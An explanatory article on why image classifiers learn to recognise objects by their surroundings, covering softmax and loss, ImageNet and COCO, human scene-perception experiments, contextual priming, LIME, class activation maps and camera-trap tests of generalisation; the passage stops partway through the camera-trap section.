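# Image classifiers that recognise objects by their surroundings

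## How an image classifier is trained and what counts as context

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of something in it, such as "hummingbird" or "keyboard". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. Their settings come from training on labelled photographs, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Objects in photographs often appear in the same surroundings. Keyboards sit near monitors, cows stand on grass, and skis appear with skiers. A network trained on such pictures learns these surroundings along with the objects. It can then report a hummingbird with high confidence when the picture shows only a bird feeder, and it can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. People also use surroundings to recognise objects, so this is not clearly a defect.

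### From pixels to confidence

A picture $x$ enters the network as a grid of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones, and the last layer but one holds the features, $\phi(x)$ in the notation that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. The network at the centre of their work, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. Nobody decides in advance what each should respond to. For every class $k$ the network then forms a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant:

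$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

The result, $f_k(x)$, is the logit, or raw score, of class $k$. The formula adds up features that respond to the object and features that respond to its surroundings without distinguishing between them.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(f_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

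*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog, whose logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials of the logits are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier predicts "chicken". Its confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, is 0.69.

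Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities exactly as they were. A high confidence therefore means that one class outscored its rivals by a wide margin, which is not the same as strong evidence that the object is there. And because the probabilities always add up to 1, the classifier has no way to answer "none of these" unless someone gave it a class for that purpose. (Why the margin so often stays wide when the object is missing has to do with training, and comes later.)

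A classifier's confidence also doesn't have to match its chance of being right. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80 of every 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes. A five-layer network of an older design was close to well calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

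During training, the program gives the network a picture whose correct class $y$ is known and computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and grows without limit as that probability nears zero. In the textbook example, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next pictures. Each logit moves in proportion to the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. If the label is "chicken", the chicken logit goes up in proportion to 0.31, while the cat and dog logits go down in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10.

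The picture affects this calculation only through the probabilities. If a monitor helps raise the probability of "keyboard" in pictures with that label, training strengthens the weights that connect monitors to the label, just as it would for a row of keys.

### One label or several

Training labels are usually image-level, meaning they name an object in the picture but do not give its position. Much of the evidence on context comes from two collections of photographs that differ in how many of these labels each picture has.

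ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million pictures, but most papers use the name for the part used in an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2012 that part had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label. The organisers found candidate pictures by typing class names into search engines, and crowd workers then confirmed that the object was there. For this task, nobody recorded what else the pictures showed. A picture of a strawberry and an apple may have only the label "strawberry", and the image does not show which of the two an algorithm should name. The organisers therefore accepted an answer if any of an algorithm's five guesses matched the label.

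The organisers of the ImageNet challenge saw that an algorithm could name an object without having found it, so in 2011 they added a localisation task, in which the algorithm also had to draw a box around the object. The task was meant to test whether algorithms had learned the appearance of "the target object itself rather than its image context".

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) built COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, because they thought existing collections held too many pictures of neatly framed objects. A search for "dog" brings up large dogs in the middle of the frame. In *Microsoft COCO*, they searched instead for pairs such as "dog + car" and got cluttered scenes, often with many other objects besides the two. Their 328,000 images contain on average 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects each. Only 10 percent show a single category, against more than 60 percent of the ImageNet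 images they used for comparison. They planned 91 categories but released 80, leaving out "desk", for example, because it was confused with "dining table".

Classification on ImageNet is single-label. The softmax makes the probabilities of the 1,000 classes sum to 1, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. Classification on COCO is multi-label, so the classifier predicts separately whether each of 80 classes is present. A sigmoid, $\sigma(f_k) = 1/(1+e^{-f_k})$, replaces the softmax and turns each logit into a probability for that class alone. Training applies the cross-entropy loss to each class separately. All 80 probabilities can be low at once, so a multi-label classifier can predict that none of the classes is present. COCO also has an outline around each labelled object, but a classifier can be trained without them. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car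 to See the Sidewalk*, trained theirs on image-level labels and kept the outlines for testing.

A detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must draw a box around every object and name each one. *OverFeat* (2013) explains that in detection there can be any number of objects, including zero, and false alarms lower the score. The detector therefore has to learn a "background" class for regions that contain no object to detect. Context still matters in detection, and Lin and colleagues chose natural scenes partly because detecting sunglasses, mobile phones or chairs depends so heavily on it.

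### Context, spurious features and harmful ones

The target object is the object that the label or the question is about. Context is everything else in the image: the scene, the background and the other objects. An object can be the target for one question and context for another. In an image of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, the monitor is the target if the question is "is there a monitor?" and context if the question is "is there a keyboard?" The desk can only be context in the COCO dataset, which was released without a desk class. A co-occurring object is one that often appears in the same images as the target object, as monitors do with keyboards.

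An object's own surface is not context. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. This error comes from the object's texture rather than its surroundings, so it is a different problem from relying on context.

Researchers measure different kinds of context, so comparing their results takes some care. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, include both the scene (a boat on open water) and other objects (skis with a skier). Shetty and colleagues count only co-occurring objects, not scene type or lighting.

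Neuhaus and colleagues use sets to define the step from harmless co-occurrence to a faulty classifier. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some cue $s$. If the class is keyboards and the cue is monitors, $C_k \cap S$ holds the pictures with both, and $S \setminus C_k$ holds the pictures with a monitor but no keyboard. The cue is a correlated feature of the class if neither of these sets is empty. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, since a single photograph of a cat on a keyboard would make cats a correlated feature of keyboards. Neuhaus and colleagues narrow it by adding that the cue frequently occurs with the object but does not guarantee that the object is present.

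A correlated feature becomes a spurious feature once the classifier uses it as a sign of the class. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the classifier as well as the data, so the same monitor can be spurious for one network and not for another. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict class $k$ when the target object is absent, that is, on images in $S \setminus C_k$.

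A cue can mislead a classifier in two ways, and the same cue can do both. The classifier may assign the class to pictures that show the cue without the object, which Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious class extension. Or, if two classes share the cue but one has more training images with it, the classifier may assign pictures of the other class to that one. In ImageNet, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

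The definition of "harmful" is too narrow because it leaves out the harm done when a classifier fails to recognise a cow without grass around it.

### Two errors, and why an ordinary test hides them

A classifier makes a context-only error when it predicts an absent object because the object's usual context is present. For example, it might report a keyboard in a photograph of a desk that has a monitor but no keyboard. It makes a missing-context error when it fails to recognise an object because the usual context is absent, such as when it misses a keyboard photographed without a monitor.

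The same set of weights can produce both false detections and misses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the keyboard logit has a constant of −3, that visible keys add 2, and that a monitor adds 4. When both are in the picture, the logit is 3 and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.95. A monitor alone gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier predicts a keyboard that isn't there. Keys alone give a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so it misses the keyboard. The classifier is right on the two common kinds of picture, an office desk with both objects and a scene with neither.

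Real image classifiers can depend on an object's surroundings to recognise it. Shetty and colleagues found that their classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard without a monitor nearby. Singh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that misses a microwave outdoors and reports a refrigerator in a kitchen that has a microwave but no refrigerator.

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the collection that they set aside before training. The test images therefore share the patterns of the training images, including any link between an object and its location. Geirhos and colleagues show why this matters with a toy problem in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new pictures of this kind very well, but when the shapes swapped positions, its accuracy fell to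 chance because it had learned the positions. Shape, number of white pixels and location each distinguish the stars from the moons equally well in the original pictures, so testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which one a network uses.

Some everyday objects are nearly always photographed with the same things around them. Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without one in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels for things like grass and sky. A classifier that missed only those 29 would still find the skis in 98.7 percent of the ski images.

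Context-only errors are even harder to detect on ImageNet. Every test image contains an object from one of the 1,000 classes, so the test never includes a picture of the cue without a listed object. This is why Neuhaus and colleagues write that a spurious class extension "cannot be detected by monitoring test performance". A cue shared between classes is easier to notice, since fountains misclassified as fireboats count as mistakes. To detect the other errors, a tester has to find or make pictures that show the object without its usual context, or the context without the object.

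Researchers mostly report the results of such tests as average precision (AP) for a single class or as mAP, the mean AP over all classes. To compute AP, they sort all images, or a detector's boxes, by score and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of entries so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the average of the precision over the levels of recall. An AP of 1 means that everything with the object ranks above everything without it.

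AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Neuhaus and colleagues use AUC to measure how much a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Their positives are ordinary test images of the class and their negatives are images of the spurious feature alone, so a value well below 1 means strong reliance.

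### Four views of the problem

That classifiers make both errors is not in dispute. What the errors show about classifiers, and what would remove them, is. Four views recur, and some researchers hold more than one:

- Context is legitimate evidence, because many objects in everyday scenes are too small or too ambiguous to identify without it, as Lin and colleagues point out.
- Reliance on context is a fault of learning, which settles on any feature that separates the classes in the training data and has no notion of what defines the object, a point that Geirhos and colleagues press.
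- The labels are to blame: a single name for a picture of several things, or a list of names without positions, does not tell a network which pixels belong to which object.
- Larger and more varied training data will cure it, a hope that Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 and that Neuhaus and colleagues found only partly fulfilled.

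## Context as an aid to recognition, and early doubts, to 2012

The view that context is legitimate evidence came into computer vision from psychology. In the 1970s experimenters began showing people pictures for a fraction of a second and found that a fitting scene made objects easier to name. In the 2000s programmers built the scene into their recognition programs on purpose. Most of them worried that these programs used too little context, and it was only towards 2011 that some began to ask what else the programs were picking up.

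### What people recognise in a glimpse

In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then very briefly a drawing of a single object. A teaching summary by ShortCutsTV (2017) lists four conditions: the object belonged in the kitchen (a loaf of bread), looked like the loaf but did not belong there (a mailbox), neither belonged nor looked like the loaf (a drum), or appeared with no scene before it. People named the object correctly most often after a matching scene, less often with no scene, and least often after a mismatching one. Their confidence rose with the resemblance between the drawing and the object they named, but the scene hardly affected it.

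Palmer showed the scene before the object, whereas Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed both in one picture. They started from five relations that hold in ordinary scenes: an object rests on something, hides what is behind it, is likely to be in that scene, is in a likely position, and has a familiar size relative to other things. They made 247 line drawings, most of which broke one or more of these relations, for example by putting a fire hydrant in a kitchen or on top of a mailbox. Each of 96 students read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second eye movement, and then saw a dot where an object had been. The student had to say whether that object was the one named.

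Students missed 24.9 percent of the objects in normal positions and 45.0 percent of those that broke a relation. Normal objects in the same drawing were unaffected, so a hydrant on its pavement was no harder to detect when a sofa floated over the street. The students had evidently understood the scene, and the difficulty came from the mismatch between the scene and the one object that didn't fit. An improbable scene was among the milder violations. Sensitivity, which accounts for both detections and false alarms, was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an improbable scene and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size.

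Students also made context-only errors, reporting a named object that was absent more often if it suited the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen, than if it did not, such as a truck. Davenport (2005) explains the objection this raises in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*. If people say "yes" to a sofa whenever they glimpse a living room, they will score well on sofas in living rooms without seeing them any better. A fair measure has to subtract the false alarms for likely objects from the detections of likely objects, but Biederman and colleagues had averaged the false alarms over likely and unlikely objects. Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) found an advantage for matching scenes when they averaged in the same way, but not when they kept the two false-alarm rates separate. They also found no advantage when people chose between two objects that both suited the scene or both did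 not. They concluded that people identify objects independently of the scene. De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle had already suspected in 1990 that the effect was guesswork after seeing. In their eye-tracking experiment, people looked longer at misplaced objects, but only after their eyes had already stopped several times in the scene.

Davenport and Potter responded in 2004 with a task in which people had to name objects themselves rather than agree with a suggested name. They pasted one prominent object into each of 28 colour photographs and swapped the objects between pairs, so that a zebra stood in a living room and a sofa on the African plains. Twelve people saw each picture once, for 80 milliseconds, and typed what the object was. They named 82 percent of the objects correctly in matching settings and 68 percent in mismatched ones. The object also affected how well people recognised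 the setting. People asked to name the setting were right 70 percent of the time when the object matched it and 54 percent when it did not. Davenport (2007) later found that people recognised two objects better when they were related, whatever the background.

Two other results from the 2004 experiments are more relevant to the comparison with classifiers. Other participants named 91 percent of the objects correctly on a plain white background, better than in any setting. This is not a pure test of context, because a white background gives the object a clean outline, and Palmer, who always showed the object by itself, did find that a matching scene helped. People also sometimes failed to name a mismatched object, such as a zebra in a living room, but in 168 such trials they typed the object that would have suited the background, such as a sofa, only once.

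Psychologists have not settled the matter since. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people in which objects that suited the scene were harder to perceive. Participants were slower to notice changes involving these objects and did worse on them in a discrimination test designed to exclude guessing.

### Contextual priming

A program can use the scene without knowing what any object in it is. Torralba (2003), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, showed how. Let $O$ stand for a hypothesis about an object: its class $o$, its location $x$ and its size $\sigma$. Let $v_L$ be the local measurements, taken from the patch where the object might be, and $v_C$ the measurements taken from the whole scene. Bayes' rule, applied with the scene held fixed, gives

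$$P(O \mid v_L, v_C) = \frac{p(v_L \mid O, v_C)}{p(v_L \mid v_C)}\;P(O \mid v_C)$$

The fraction is the local evidence, which is large when the patch looks more like the object than patches in such a scene usually do. The last factor is the prior, the probability of the object given the scene before anyone has examined the patch.

To get the prior, the program runs filters over the picture that respond to edges of various directions and degrees of coarseness, and compresses their output into a short list of numbers. A street with tall façades and a kitchen full of small horizontal surfaces produce different lists. From training pictures with and without the object, the program learns which lists go with it. It then splits the prior into factors:

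$$P(O \mid v_C) = P(\sigma \mid x, o, v_C)\;P(x \mid o, v_C)\;P(o \mid v_C)$$

From right to left, these are the probability that the class is present, where it is likely to be, and how large it should look there. Before running a car detector, the program can use the first to decide whether to search for cars, and the others to decide where and at what scale.

As a made-up example of how the scene and local evidence combine, suppose the prior probability of a car is 0.6 in a street and 0.01 in a kitchen. If a blurred patch's appearance is twice as likely when it shows a car as when it doesn't, the probability of a car is 0.75 in the street and 0.02 in the kitchen. If the patch is sharp and its appearance is 500 times as likely when it shows a car, the local evidence outweighs the scene, and the probability is 0.83 even in the kitchen.

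Using log odds instead of probabilities turns the product into a sum of a local term and a scene term. The keyboard logit is also such a sum, but Torralba's program stores the two terms separately, so a programmer can inspect the scene term or leave it out. The prior is correct only for pictures that resemble the ones it came from.

### Correcting labels by the company they keep

Torralba uses a summary of the scene as context. *Scenes vs. Objects*, by Rabinovich and Belongie, contrasts models of this kind with ones that use relations among the objects. Rabinovich, Vedaldi and colleagues built an early model of the second kind in 2007. Their paper, *Objects in Context*, gives the example of a tennis match in which a program has labelled the regions "tennis court", "person", "tennis racket" and "lemon". A lemon and a tennis ball look alike, but the other three labels show that the object must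 be a tennis ball.

Their program cuts a picture into segments $S_1, \dots, S_k$ and computes for each segment a probability for every label from its appearance alone. It then looks for the set of labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that scores best jointly:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_k \mid S_1,\dots,S_k) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\prod_{i} p(c_i \mid S_i)\;\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j}\phi(c_i,c_j)\Big)$$

The product represents appearance, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\phi(c_i,c_j)$ is high for labels that often share an image. The program learns it by counting how often each pair occurs together in the training images.

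Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 68.4 percent on MSRC, a small collection of photographs, and from 61.8 to 74.2 percent on PASCAL, a 20-class collection used for an annual competition. Rabinovich and colleagues also tried taking co-occurrence data from outside the pictures, using a Google service that listed things related to a given word. With it, accuracy reached 58.1 percent on MSRC but only 63.4 percent on PASCAL. The service gave only a crude yes or no for each pair, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Counts from the training images may also have worked better because they reflect patterns particular to that collection, which the test images share. The program also introduced some errors, changing a correct "building" and a correct "grass" to wrong labels that suited their neighbours better.

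### How much detectors gained

Such gains were hard to compare, because each group tested on pictures it had chosen itself. Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* (2009), observed that people who needed a strong detector, for a product or a competition, nearly always went back to one that examined only a small window of the picture. So they added context to a leading detector of that kind and tested it on the standard PASCAL test of 2008. Their program predicted from the whole scene whether an object was present, where it was, and how large. It also estimated the terrain by matching each picture against some six million photographs with known locations. It then used these estimates to rescore the detector's boxes.

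Adding context raised mAP from 18.2 to 19.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. A further step, which traced the outline of each candidate object and judged it again, raised it to 22.0. With a newer detector, mAP rose from 22.4 to 23.4 and then to 23.9. Divvala and colleagues count the outline step as a use of context, but it mostly improves the view of the object itself. If context means everything outside the target object, it added about one point with either detector.

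The gains were largest for small and partly hidden objects. For objects below the median size, AP rose from 6.7 to 12.0, and for larger ones from 9.3 to 9.7. For partly hidden objects it rose from 4.8 to 7.5, and for unobstructed ones from 10.4 to 11.5. Some of this gain probably came from the outline step, since small aeroplanes improved most, and on the full test aeroplanes owed most of their gain to that step. Adding the scene lowered AP for cows and bicycles. With context, the detector also lost some confident, correct detections of birds, cars, chairs and televisions, mostly where the object was outside its usual setting. These are missing-context errors, which the detector had not made before the programmers added context by hand.

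### When appearance runs out

The case for accepting that drawback rests on objects that nobody could identify without their surroundings. In a well-known demonstration, a blurred street scene contains two dark blobs that are identical except that one is rotated by 90 degrees, and viewers take one for a car and the other for a pedestrian. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) tested people with low-resolution images and found that they named an object about as accurately from its surroundings alone as from its appearance alone.

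Torralba's formula shows why no better detector will remove this need. When a patch is so small or blurred that it looks the same whatever it shows, the local evidence supports every hypothesis equally, and the best guess depends only on the prior. A program that ignores the prior will then be wrong more often, on average, than one that uses it. The argument is sound, but it applies only to pictures from the same distribution as those behind the prior. It also justifies relying heavily on context only when the object is hard to see, which a large, sharp cow on a beach is not.

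### Doubts about the collections

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) examined whether the collections did represent the world. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve well-known collections a picture came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by chance. Since the collections differed in purpose, they repeated the test using only cropped cars from five of them, and the classifier was still right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. One collection had more cars seen from the side, and another had more racing cars.

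They then trained classifiers on one collection to find images with cars and tested them on the others. Average precision was 53.4 out of 100 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. With Caltech-101, a collection of mostly single, centred objects, it fell from 96.9 to 26.7. The score of a detector that judged cropped boxes also fell, from 72.4 to 44.8, so background can't be the whole explanation.

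Torralba and Efros suspected four causes: which pictures the collectors selected, how photographers framed them, how labellers named things, and which pictures served as negatives, the examples without the object. They thought the last had received the least attention. To test it, they kept each detector's own positive examples but drew the negatives from six collections combined, and performance fell by about 20 percent for three of the collections. The choice of negatives bears most directly on context, because if the pictures without boats contain hardly any open water, a classifier can use water to separate the two groups almost as well as it can use boats.

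Choi, Torralba and Willsky raised the same doubt about context models in *Context Models and Out-of-Context Objects* (2012). Researchers had judged these models almost entirely by how much they improved recognition, which favours a strong prior when the pictures are ordinary. Choi and colleagues collected photographs of objects in the wrong place and set the task of finding the object that did not belong. A program that simply lowers the score of anything that doesn't fit will miss the object it should report. They found that physical support, meaning which object rests on which, helped with both ordinary recognition and finding out-of-context objects.

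### People and networks on the same pictures

Direct comparisons between people and machines came only after deep networks had replaced these systems. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020), in *Putting Visual Object Recognition in Context*, varied how much of an object's surroundings people could see, how sharp the surroundings were, whether they suited the object and when they appeared. Suitable surroundings helped people recognise objects, while unsuitable ones made recognition harder. A network with one stream for the object and another for its context was nearly as accurate as people. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, used a simulated household to make objects from 36 classes float, change size or appear in the wrong room. Standard networks did worse than people on these scenes, but a network designed to weigh object against context reached human-level performance.

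People, too, are slower and less accurate when an object appears in an odd setting, especially if they see it only briefly or the image is blurred. In both comparisons, however, the marked object was really there and the task was to name it, so the results are evidence about missing-context errors but not context-only errors. The best human evidence on context-only errors is still the false alarms of 1982, from students who had a name suggested to them, and the single imaginary object reported in 168 trials in 2004, from people who did not. Neither case resembles a classifier that has unlimited time with a sharp photograph of a bird feeder and reports, with high confidence, a hummingbird that isn't there.

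## The first cases in deep networks and how they were found, 2015 to 2019

The deep networks that became standard after 2012 have no separate scene term like the one in Torralba's program. Anything they use from an object's surroundings is stored somewhere among millions of learned weights, so researchers had to find it by experiment. Some generated the image that a network scores highest for a class, and some marked the parts of a photograph that raised a score. Others moved objects or cameras, or read through a network's mistakes one at a time. Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others, and perhaps the best-known case, the wolf in the snow, gives the weakest evidence about ordinary classifiers.

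### Dumbbells that came with an arm

In June 2015 three people at Google ran a trained classifier in reverse. Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, held the weights fixed and changed the picture. They started from random noise and shifted the pixels little by little towards a chosen class, such as "banana". Written as a formula, the search is for

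$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[f_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of the class, $R(x)$ is a penalty for pictures that do not resemble natural ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. In natural pictures, for instance, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Without such a constraint the method does not work very well.

For "dumbbell", the search produced images of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

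The pictures are good evidence that arms raise this network's dumbbell score, but they do not show by how much. The search adds anything that raises the score, however slightly, so an arm in the result could reflect a strong dependence or a weak one. The pictures also do not show whether the network would label an arm alone "dumbbell", or whether it would miss a dumbbell on a rack. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes methods like this one, which generate examples, from attribution, which is used to find the parts of a given picture that are responsible for a given output. Attribution is the more useful of the two for examining a particular mistake by a classifier.

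### LIME and the wolf in the snow

An early and influential attribution method treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain why a classifier gave a photograph $x$ a certain class, the program does the following:

1. It cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike.
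2. It makes many altered copies $z$, in each of which it keeps a random selection of the patches and paints the others grey. A row of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which patches it kept.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and notes the probability $f(z)$ of the class.
4. It gives each copy a weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that still resemble the photograph count most.
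5. It fits a simple sum, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, that predicts the classifier's output from the patches alone. It chooses the weights $w$ to make the following error small, and allows only a fixed number of patches a weight other than zero:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The explanation is the patches with the largest positive weights. In a made-up example, a photograph has two patches, a dog and the snow behind it. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 with both patches visible, 0.7 with only the snow, 0.1 with only the dog and 0 with neither, so the fitted weights are 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the dog.

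Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on Google's Inception network with a photograph of an acoustic guitar and a Labrador. The network's first answer was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. LIME traced this answer to patches covering the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each explanation took about ten minutes to compute. They noted that no patch can explain why a classifier calls every sepia photograph "retro", because the colour is everywhere, and that a sum of the patches' separate effects cannot express a combination, such as a monitor that counts only when there is a desk under it.

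Ribeiro and colleagues made the wolf classifier bad on purpose, in a separate test of whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

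The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. Ten of the 27 said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing the LIME explanations for the same ten pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but some of the change may have come from further thought, because there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without the explanations.

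This experiment provides evidence about how people respond to explanations. It did not measure how often a normally trained classifier confuses wolves with huskies, although later papers sometimes cite it as if it did. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe it as showing that an Inception network relied on snow to identify wolves. However, the Inception network supplied only low-level features, and the reliance on snow came from 20 photographs that the experimenters had chosen to produce it.

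### Heat maps

LIME needs thousands of altered copies. A faster way is to read the answer out of the network itself, and in 2016 Zhou and colleagues showed how to do this for networks of a common design. In these networks, which include the ResNet-50, each of the features $\phi_j$ is an average over positions. The last layers compute a coarse grid of values $A_j(u)$ for every feature, with one value for each of $N$ positions $u$ in the picture, and the network then averages each grid into a single number. Substituting these averages into the formula for the logit gives

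$$f_k(x) = b_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_u M_k(u), \qquad M_k(u) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,A_j(u)$$

The grid $M_k$ is the class activation map, or CAM. Its average, plus the constant, equals the logit, so the map splits the score for "keyboard" into contributions from each position. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours the high values red. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, extends CAM to networks that do not end in an average. In place of $w_{kj}$ it uses the average rate at which the logit changes when the values in grid $j$ change, and it sets negative totals to zero. For networks that do end in an average, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, with the negative parts removed.

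A red area over the monitor in a picture classified as "keyboard" is a good reason for suspicion. It is less than proof, partly because every layer mixes each position with its neighbours. By the last layer, each value in the grid depends on a large part of the picture, so the area over the keys can turn red because a monitor stands behind them. The map also explains a logit, whereas the prediction depends on differences between logits. A water jet that raised "fireboat" and "fountain" equally would be red in both maps and would have no influence on which of the two the network chose. And as Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, point out, such a map gives a location without giving the property that the network has learned to represent there. (A later line of work looks for the smallest set of pixels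 that is enough for a prediction, which at least settles whether the context suffices by itself.)

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect. Using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of a single class. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to clean pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how many it now assigned to the class trained with the cue. They called a network defective if more than 85 percent switched, and sound if fewer than 10 percent switched for every cue and class.

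They then compared the heat maps of defective and sound networks, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a defective network was given a picture of a hand with the tag, its maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So the maps do show a visible cue if the user has a picture that contains it. But the maps of sound networks, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for dogs. A conspicuous object tends to be highlighted whether or not the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

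An unsuspecting user might have only images of hands without the tag. On these, the maps of defective and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the defect. On their own scale, however, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the methods did respond to the defect. The conclusion still holds in practice, because a user with a single network has no sound one to compare it with and cannot tell from a map of an untagged hand that the network would react to a tag.

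In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, said on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The median rating for the defective classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. It fell to 2 only among participants who were warned and also saw scores for named concepts, which require someone to name the suspected cue in advance. The students in the wolf study had an easier task, because snow fills much of a picture and nearly half of them had thought of it before they saw any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and their four methods colour single pixels instead of a coarse grid, so their figures apply to it only by analogy.

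### Cows on the beach and cameras at new sites

More direct evidence comes from showing a network the same kind of object in new surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows and the top five labels that Clarifai, a commercial service, gave each one. Clarifai labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also taken by the sea, got "mammal" but not "cow". The last two are missing-context errors, but three photographs only illustrate the problem and don't show how common it is, and "cow" may have ranked sixth.

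The experiment used pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which are triggered when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer decides what to frame. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animals. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites. They used the remaining site for tuning.

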